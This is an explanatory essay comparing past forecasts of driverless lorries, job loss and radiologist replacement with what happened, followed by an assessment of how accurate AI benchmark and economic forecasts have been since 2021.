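Cotra's model estimates only when developers could afford to train a powerful AI system. Anyone who wants to know what AI will do to their job also needs to know when employers will use it on a large scale (deployment) and when they will employ fewer people as a result (job loss). Lorry driving is a good case for measuring the gaps between these dates, because many people predicted in the 2010s that machines would soon take over the job, and several of their deadlines have passed.

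### The claims and their deadlines

The best-known early forecast was too cautious. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that would be very hard to computerise. They could hardly imagine anyone writing down rules for everything an American driver takes in when turning left across oncoming traffic. That spring, the best vehicle in a desert race for driverless cars covered about seven miles of a course more than 140 miles long. Yet by 2010 Google's cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional help from the people aboard. Levy and Murnane, like Dreyfus, were right about hand-written rules but did not foresee how well programs could learn from examples.

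By 2016 many people had gone to the opposite extreme. In April, convoys of lorries from several countries drove to Rotterdam in "platoons", in which a radio link makes each lorry brake and accelerate with the one in front. Although every lorry had a driver, the website Robohub promised in its headline that millions of jobs would be automated. Perlongo (2016), in *The driverless truck is coming*, added that the main barrier was regulation, not the technology.

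In October 2016 a lorry from Otto, a small company that Uber had just bought, delivered beer about 120 miles across Colorado. The driver left his seat on the motorway but stayed in the cab. The run took place in light traffic and good weather, under police supervision, according to the International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017).

The forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, also collected earlier forecasts. Many used a scale from 0 to 5, on which a level 4 vehicle needs no human backup but works only in specified conditions. At a conference in 2014, 220 self-described experts forecast when level 4 vehicles would be on American motorways. Their median date was 2020, and three quarters chose a year between 2018 and 2024. The Dutch research organisation TNO thought level 4 platoons would be possible on all European motorways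 by 2025. Another group did not expect independent driverless vehicles before about 2035.

The forum then wrote four scenarios. In the most cautious, driverless lorries never reach public roads within twenty years. In the other three, they arrive slowly from about 2030, on all long-distance routes from 2028, or on half of those routes from 2021. If they spread quickly, 3.4 to 4.4 million of the 6.4 million driving jobs expected in Europe and the United States in 2030 would become redundant.

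The forum said that the scenarios were "not probabilistic forecasts". Work Truck's *Autonomous Trucks Could Kill Millions of Jobs by 2030* (2017) mentioned in the text that the largest figure came from one scenario, but its headline gave only the number and the year. The calculation also allowed no time between deployment and job loss, so if driverless lorries covered 60% of the distance, 60% of drivers lost their jobs at once. The forum conceded that this probably exaggerated the fall in driver jobs, because cheaper transport would lead customers to send more freight.

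Goldman Sachs also predicted that driverless vehicles would eliminate 25,000 jobs a month once they became widespread. In 2018 Uber published an estimate of about a million self-driving lorries on American roads in 2028, as reported in The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Tech Won't Displace Truckers, Biased Studies Claim*. Uber's researchers wrote of adding the lorries to a "scenario", so the million may have been an assumption of their model. Uber expected the number of driving jobs to rise, because cheaper long-distance transport would create more local work. It closed its lorry programme in July 2018.

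AI researchers were also optimistic. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, their median forecast was that machines would be able to do a lorry driver's job better and more cheaply than a person by 2027. This forecast was about feasibility, so it could come true even if machines replaced no drivers.

British ministers mostly made forecasts about self-driving vehicles in general rather than lorries. In 2017 the chancellor, Philip Hammond, said that fully driverless cars would be on British roads by 2021. In 2022 the government planned to introduce self-driving vehicles more widely by 2025 and said that lorries with self-driving features could be using motorways within a year.

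In *Driverless?*, Viscelli (2018) interviewed engineers, hauliers and drivers, and rejected the common claim that automation threatened all 2.1 million American drivers of heavy lorries. He counted 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk, because those drivers spend most of their time on motorways and have few other duties. He thought driverless lorries might not routinely handle city streets for several decades.

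In Viscelli's most likely scenario, a local driver brings a trailer to a depot beside the motorway, a driverless lorry hauls it to a depot near its destination, and another local driver delivers it. He expected this to create at least 100,000 jobs around the depots. Local deliveries could grow enough that driving jobs might increase overall, but the new jobs would probably pay less. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also expected a gradual change, with at least another decade before driverless systems could operate over large areas.

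### What happened

In 2019 Starsky Robotics sent a lorry about nine miles along a Florida highway with nobody aboard. The company closed the following year. Its founder wrote that machine learning had improved much more slowly at handling rare situations than investors expected. TuSimple drove a lorry 80 miles in Arizona with nobody aboard in December 2021, but two years later it began to close its American business. Embark, which investors had valued at about $5 billion in 2021, sold itself for $71 million in 2023. That summer Waymo, a sister company of Google, suspended its lorry programme to concentrate on taxis. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the sector in the early 2020s as "a graveyard of failed startups".

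The American company Aurora survived and, after postponing its launch several times, began a commercial driverless service between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks Paccar, which made the lorries, asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat. Aurora said that this had nothing to do with safety and that the observer did not control the vehicle (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

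Jacobs reports in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* that Aurora had 30 lorries in early 2026 and counted ten of them as fully driverless, though many of its vehicles still carried an observer. In July Aurora introduced lorries from another manufacturer, International, with nobody in the front seats, though an employee sometimes rides in the back to help with breakdowns.

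Aurora reported nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June and more than 500,000 by October. An American lorry driver averages about 76,000 miles a year, according to the International Transport Forum, so six or seven drivers would cover 500,000 miles in a year.

Aurora intended to have 200 driverless lorries in operation by the end of 2026. In late October it had built just over 20 of the new model and expected to reach 20 a week in early December, according to *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* in Land Line, a magazine published by a drivers' association that opposes looser rules for driverless lorries. finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reports that hardware supply delays and component checks had slowed assembly. At 20 a week, Aurora would build fewer than 100 lorries in December, so it probably could not meet its target unless it built many in November.

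Its competitor Kodiak has run lorries without drivers for an oil-industry customer in the desert of West Texas. It still used observers for runs on the motorway between Dallas and Houston in the autumn and planned to remove them by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Volvo and the Canadian company Waabi are testing on the same road.

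In other countries, driverless lorries have advanced furthest at mines, ports and industrial sites, where the operator controls the traffic. A Chinese state company put a hundred into service at one mine in Inner Mongolia in 2025. The developer Pony.ai has worked on convoys on Chinese motorways in which a person rides in the first lorry and the others follow by themselves. The Swedish company Einride runs lorries without a cab on short, slow routes.

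Germany has allowed level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but EU rules from 2022 limited manufacturers to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but in 2025 ministers expected the whole system to be in force only in the second half of 2027, so the British forecasts for 2021 and 2025 both failed.

There is no sign that any of this has reduced the number of drivers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million jobs for drivers of heavy lorries in 2016 and 2.2 million in 2024. In Europe, hauliers have mostly complained that they can't find enough drivers. A few dozen driverless lorries could not have changed these totals noticeably, so we can't yet tell from the figures whether driverless lorries will reduce employment once they are common.

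### Why it took so long

Motorway driving is harder to automate than it looks, because most miles are uneventful but a lorry must also handle rare events, such as a burst tyre or a pedestrian on the carriageway. A short demonstration reveals almost nothing about how it would handle them. A lorry that needed human rescue once every 1,000 miles on average would still complete a 120-mile run like Otto's without help almost nine times in ten. But over 225,000 miles a year, it would need rescuing 225 times, often at full speed.

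Proving that a system is safe takes longer still. In round numbers, suppose that human lorry drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. If a driverless system were exactly as dangerous, the chance that it would have no fatal crash in *n* miles is

e^(−*n* / 100,000,000).

A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its system is safer than human drivers. Aurora's 500,000 miles are less than a five-hundredth of that. Aurora claimed a perfect safety record after 250,000 miles, but an average human driver would very probably have had no fatal crash over that distance either.

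Companies can shorten the process with simulations, supervised driving and records of less serious crashes, which happen more often. Aurora also compiles a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and has had an outside company review it. But the most direct evidence can only come from large fleets, which have to be allowed on the road before that evidence exists. At 225,000 miles a year each, 200 lorries would take almost seven years to drive 300 million miles, and 1,000 lorries would take sixteen months.

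Lorries also need to see much further ahead than city cars. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*,

where *v* is its speed, *t* the time before it starts to brake and *a* its deceleration. At 65 miles an hour a lorry covers 29 metres a second. If it reacts in half a second and slows by 3 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs about 155 metres. A car at 25 miles an hour on a dry city street needs about 14. The laser scanners on Google's early cars could see about 120 metres, which was ample in town but too short for this lorry. A lorry's sensors must also distinguish a harmless plastic bag from a lump of metal at that distance, because braking hard for every bag would be dangerous too.

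Driving is also only part of the job. Viscelli lists coupling trailers, refuelling, inspections, paperwork, loading, and dealing with customers. A haulier who removes the driver must find someone else to do these tasks or reorganise the work so that nobody has to do them on the road. Aurora's lorries also can't sound their horns, according to the Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*

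American federal rules require the driver of a stopped lorry to place warning triangles around it. In October 2026 the regulator let driverless lorries use flashing beacons on the cab instead, despite objections from drivers and safety groups. The exemption lasts five years, according to *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site.

Perlongo was still wrong to call regulation the main barrier. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed vehicles without a person aboard, but the first commercial driverless lorry service there started eight years later. A manufacturer, rather than a regulator, put the observer back into Aurora's cabs. Regulation mattered more in California, which issued its first permits for testing driverless lorries only in August 2026. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, had sued to overturn the rules behind the permits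 (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

Forecasters underestimated the cost as well. The International Transport Forum thought driverless operation could reduce the running costs of long-distance freight by about 30%, and its industry partners expected the equipment to add perhaps less than 5% to the cost of making a lorry. Those estimates were for a mature technology, and companies first had to pay for years of development. Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million. It lost another $234 million in the third quarter of 2026, again on revenue of $3 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

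Under one recent contract, Kodiak will supply a haulier with 75 driverless lorries and charge 97 cents a mile for the self-driving system, more than the 90 to 92 cents that a human driver costs in the southern United States, including taxes and other expenses. 24tv.ua's *Автопілот для фури коштує як живий водій*, a Ukrainian report on the deal, explains that the customer gains because the lorries can run for longer hours. American drivers may drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest, while Aurora's lorries cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix in about 15 hours without one. A lorry that runs three times as far each year spreads its purchase price over three times as many miles, though it also wears out sooner.

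Driverless lorries may become cheaper. Aurora's second-generation hardware costs less than half as much as its first, and the company is aiming for a subscription price of 85 cents a mile or more, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). The industry expects to match the cost of conventional haulage by 2028, but this forecast comes from companies that are selling driverless lorries.

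### From capability to job loss

To see how the delays add up, suppose a country has 300,000 long-distance drivers. In 2026 a company builds a lorry that can do their motorway work, but it needs until the end of 2029 to prove that the lorry is safe and get permission everywhere. It sells 1,000 lorries in 2030 and doubles its sales every year.

Suppose each driverless lorry replaces three drivers. This is realistic if a lorry drives 225,000 miles a year, as planned for each of Kodiak's 75 lorries, and a person drives 76,000. Suppose also that 10% of the remaining drivers retire or change jobs each year, and that the amount of freight stays the same. Hauliers would then dismiss drivers only if the lorries replaced more drivers in a year than left anyway.

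| Year | New lorries | Jobs replaced | Drivers who leave anyway | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 2031 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 29,700 | 0 |
| 2032 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 29,100 | 0 |
| 2033 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 27,900 | 0 |
| 2034 | 16,000 | 48,000 | 25,500 | 22,500 |
| 2035 | 32,000 | 96,000 | 20,700 | 75,300 |

A forecaster who said in 2026 that machines could now replace long-distance drivers would have been right about what the machines could do, but hauliers don't dismiss any drivers until eight years later. At the end of 2033, 15,000 driverless lorries are on the road and hauliers have eliminated 45,000 jobs by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone. A newspaper might reasonably report at that point that the fears were exaggerated. By the end of 2035, hauliers have dismissed almost 98,000 drivers and 63% of the original jobs are gone.

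Real hauliers might sack drivers sooner or need more of them for local work. For instance, Aurora announced in July 2026 that the haulier Value Truck plans to use driverless lorries between Dallas and Laredo and let its own drivers concentrate on local freight. This is close to the division of work Viscelli predicted, though a company introducing driverless lorries has good reason to promise that its drivers will keep their jobs.

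Aurora plans to grow much faster than in the example. It expects to have 1,000 lorries at the end of 2027 and 30,000 in 2030, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes*, so its fleet would have to triple every year. If each lorry replaced three drivers, 30,000 would do the work of about 90,000 people. That is nearly a third of the jobs Viscelli considered at risk but only about 4% of all American jobs driving heavy lorries. The orders are less certain than the plan suggests. The haulier Charger Logistics has signed up for as many as 500 lorries, but the agreement isn't binding.

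### Robotaxis and radiologists

Viscelli gave reasons why lorries might become driverless before other vehicles: motorways have no junctions or cyclists, and hauliers care about costs. But driverless taxis reached the public first. Waymo opened a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020 and had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025. Herger (2026) wrote in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45* that by autumn 2026 robotaxis were "slowly becoming commonplace" while driverless lorries were still rare.

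Taxis had advantages that forecasters underrated. They drive slowly enough in cities to stop within a few metres, and a taxi that can't handle a situation can usually pull over without much danger. Waymo could also map one district in detail, drive millions of miles there and then expand. It has now driven enough to compare its serious injury rate with that of human drivers, and reports that its own is much lower.

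Waymo's rival Cruise lost its Californian permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit first. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service the next year.

The best-known failed prediction about replacing a profession concerned radiologists, who diagnose illness from X-rays and other scans, rather than lorry drivers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

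Hospitals now use hundreds of AI tools that read images, and some match specialists at particular tasks. But the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Radiologists also decide which scans to order, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors, and hospitals have been ordering more scans. Hinton later said he had been thinking only about reading images and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

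Following Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have worsened the shortage of them. He was partly right about capability, but he generalised from one task to a whole profession. Lorry forecasters made the same mistake when they counted everyone who drives a heavy lorry as a motorway driver.

### Which deadlines are still open?

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
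| Conference experts' median for level 4 vehicles on US motorways | 2020 | Aurora's lorry service started in 2025 |
| TNO: level 4 platoons possible on all European motorways | 2025 | Failed |
| British government: wider introduction of self-driving vehicles | 2025 | Failed |
| 2016 AI Impacts survey: machines can do a lorry driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Open |
| Uber: about a million self-driving lorries | 2028 | Open, but almost certain to fail |
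| International Transport Forum: 3.4 to 4.4 million jobs redundant in the fast scenarios | 2030 | Open, but almost certain to fail |
| No independent driverless vehicles before this date | About 2035 | Too late, if limited routes in the US count |

The survey forecast will probably also fail if a machine has to do the whole job, including driving on city streets and unloading. If motorway driving is enough, whether the forecast comes true depends on whether using the machine costs less than a driver's wages by the end of 2027.

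The International Transport Forum's forecast of 3.4 million redundant jobs has until 2030 to come true, but the driverless lorries that were supposed to appear on half of all long-distance routes from 2021 did not. Even if each lorry replaced four people, hauliers would need 850,000 of them by 2030 to eliminate that many jobs, whereas Aurora hopes to have 30,000.

The conference experts' median forecast for the technology was about five years too early, and three quarters of them chose a year earlier than the one in which the service began. That error is modest compared with Simon's chess forecast, which was thirty years too early. Forecasts of mass unemployment among drivers will be much further off, since almost none of it has begun. Viscelli's estimate has held up better so far, but he set no date by which those jobs would go, so it hasn't been tested in the same way.

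### How far does the comparison with other AI go?

AI systems that work entirely in software face some of the same difficulties. A program that writes a good contract in a demonstration may still make a costly mistake in one contract out of a thousand, and a law firm can't discover this from ten examples. Professionals also do many things besides their most visible task, and someone must accept legal responsibility for the result. These obstacles can keep a system out of offices long after it has passed a difficult exam.

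Other causes of delay affect software much less. Aurora must build and insure each new lorry, whereas a developer can copy a program to any computer powerful enough to run it. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after its release. Most office work requires no permit. People can also often check a document before it does harm, but nobody can check a lorry's decision to brake before it takes effect. Companies can therefore release imperfect software and improve it while people use it, which would be reckless with a forty-ton vehicle.

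The comparison is weakest for AGI. Drivers and radiologists kept their jobs partly because machines could do only some of their tasks. A system that could do every non-physical task in an occupation would leave people only the physical tasks and those that customers or the law reserve for humans. Employers might still take years to reorganise their work around it, but they would not need people to take over the hard part, as Viscelli's local drivers would at the depot.

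## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been since 2021?

The people who predicted driverless lorries rarely gave probabilities or said beforehand what would prove them wrong. Since 2021 several organisers have asked AI forecasters to do both, often for questions that can be settled within three years. Many concern benchmarks, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems.

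### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting website Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
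| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had given a 90% probability. Steinhardt's own predictions would have been less accurate than theirs. In 2021 the best system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems, and he was astonished that the forecasters expected a score of 52% by 2025. A system almost reached that score three years early.

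The size of the miss on MATH was partly due to chance. Google announced Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. If it had waited one more day, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' real mistake was to give almost no probability to such a large jump.

The prizes came to about $20 per person for each question, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard, and the website limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Samotsvety had no limit on the uncertainty it could express, and it still gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

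Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the 2023 deadline. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reported that the best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, slightly below his median, and that the MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The MMLU result again fell far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range. He ranked the Metaculus forecasters about level with himself and ahead of the rest, though on only two questions.

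Soon after that deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a tool that ran computer code. That score would not have counted, because the rules barred calculators. A program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which doesn't test the same skill.

### Superforecasters against experts

The largest comparison of superforecasters with subject experts began in 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The results on AI appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

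| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

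The percentages for the three benchmarks are presumably the chances forecasters gave of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a calibrated forecaster's percentages should average about 50% over many questions, because half the results should land above the forecaster's median and half below. Both groups were far below that. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so they are much weaker evidence of poor calibration than four independent failures would be.

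The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even lower. Before most of them had taken Minerva into account, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters made up for their results on AI partly by being less wrong about climate technology. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected a larger fall in the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and were further off. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in AI too, but there it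 made them less accurate.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored the rules. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

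The tournament also allowed a partial test of whether people who forecast the near future accurately are more reliable about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters disagreed about AI risk about as much as everyone else, so their accuracy provides little evidence for either the worried or the unworried view. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

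### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Respondents to a survey by the website AI Digest expected much faster progress. Half of the 421 respondents thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. They also forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

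| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research engineering, where 1 is a human expert's standard | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
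| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench was slightly too high. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some respondents expected companies to hide high scores on it, since a model that wins hacking contests would attract scrutiny.

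The OSWorld forecast is harder to judge. Epoch AI called it fairly close when it put the result at 66.3%, then corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The benchmark's developers had also replaced or changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so people were forecasting results on a somewhat different test from the one eventually used.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because the errors of early and late respondents nearly cancelled out. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result among those who answered before the announcement, and around 10% too high among those who answered after it. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, and o3 scored at most 18.7% when Epoch AI tested it. The final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, so the true improvement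 during 2025 was larger than a comparison with OpenAI's figure suggests.

Respondents were less accurate about OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a CBRN weapon. They gave a 60% chance of an increase in the cybersecurity rating and 65% for the rating of models acting on their own, and both increased. The median forecasts on these three questions have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

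Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration, but for revenue only 58% did. People who expected fast technical progress evidently still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. On the survey's scoring scale, where individual results ran from about −6 to 2, their average was −0.01 and the other group's was 0.06, a difference that was not statistically significant. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI. Some think high scores mean AGI is near, while others think benchmarks leave out most of what makes work difficult, and one year of scores isn't enough to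 show which view is right.

### The LEAP panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the monthly survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The survey is due to run for three years, which is long enough to find out who forecasts AI well.

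AI systems have already exceeded several of the panel's forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's 33% is for the set from the third quarter of 2025. That set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's article, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and each further problem would have added almost seven percentage points. A score of 53% on a set of that size would mean solving eight problems.

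In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that the best AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length as the time a skilled human would need for the task. The best model's estimate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

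Most panelists also expected people to use AI for about 4% of work in the United States at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, according to Todd. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

As with the survey milestones that arrived early, a forecast can be proven wrong before its deadline only if it was too cautious. These results may therefore make the panel look more pessimistic than it will once all the deadlines have passed.

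ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with the accuracy of a group of superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported.

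AI systems have tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench but not yet beaten them, and superforecasters had warned that even a win might mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects their reasons. The people and the AI systems answered different questions, though the organisers adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions are about weather, sport or share prices, where fast access to data helps. And if enough systems take the test, one may win by luck. These doubts are reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in them because it sells superforecasters' services.

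### A question the panel's organisers misreported

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid AI progress as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. LEAP's first report described this as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, although the experts had not given that probability.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that asking what share of a panel will choose "rapid" progress is different from asking how likely rapid progress is, even for a perfectly rational person. For example, someone certain that progress will be moderate might still answer that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid", because they expect panelists to disagree about what they have seen. It also argues that many respondents probably misread the survey question because it was so long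 and complicated.

In November 2025 the organisers corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. They had asked the question this way because they wanted a forecast they could score. They maintained that the correction didn't affect their main findings, which is true of the forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, since those questions asked for the quantities directly. The panel's AGI question uses a similar vote but asks for the probability of a majority, which avoids this confusion.

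### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts with about eighteen months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Heads of AI companies were the main exception. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025, in line with Epoch AI's figure, and 94% by September 2026.

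One cause was that forecasters expected a return to an older, slower trend. AI had improved faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. Suppose some measure of ability used to double every eight months and now doubles every four. In a year, it would grow 2.8-fold on the old trend and eightfold on the new one. A forecaster who compromises on six months predicts fourfold growth, half of what happens if the faster trend continues. The compromise was sensible given what people knew at the time.

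Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise. On many benchmarks, scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the top. Suppose a system scores 2%, which means its odds of solving a random problem are 1 to 49. If those odds double every four months, its score will be about 14% after one year, 57% after two and 91% after three.

| Months from start | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
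|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 14% | 57% | 91% |

Someone who sees a gain of 12 points in the first year and expects the same gain again will predict 26% for the second year, less than half the true score. Yet the system's underlying improvement was the same in both years. An early rise from 2% to 4% therefore matters more than it looks, and Todd compares it to a rise from 10% to 20%.

Knowing about the curve doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Some AI Digest respondents argued that SWE-bench scores had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon approach 90%, but the score stopped at 81%. The method also requires knowing how fast the odds are growing, which is hard to estimate when a benchmark is only a few months old.

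Old data caused smaller errors. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined annualised revenue, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still $11 billion too low. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the outdated figure explained only part of the error.

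Some people kept underestimating AI even after they had seen these results. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published forecasts for the year, including one for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time. By early March that forecast already looked too low, according to the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Others overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

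Almost all forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in these years, with exceptions such as SWE-bench and the altered images. This is limited evidence of a lasting bias toward caution, because most of the misses came from two surprises, the sudden improvement of language models in 2022 and the faster progress after 2024. A forecaster who simply corrects for past caution will overestimate progress if the next surprise is a slowdown.

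### Forecasts of jobs and growth

Forecasters have so far been more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected little to happen. Todd, for example, wrote that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". By October 2026, AI had not had large effects on economic growth or total employment.

This was an easier test than the benchmarks. Predicting no change would have passed it, as it did on many questions in the 2022 tournament. AI companies' revenue can also be twice what was expected without much effect on economic growth, because $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of the American economy.

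The longer-term forecasts have not resolved yet. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about economic growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, respondents expected almost no extra growth under slow progress and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year under moderate progress. Under rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year.

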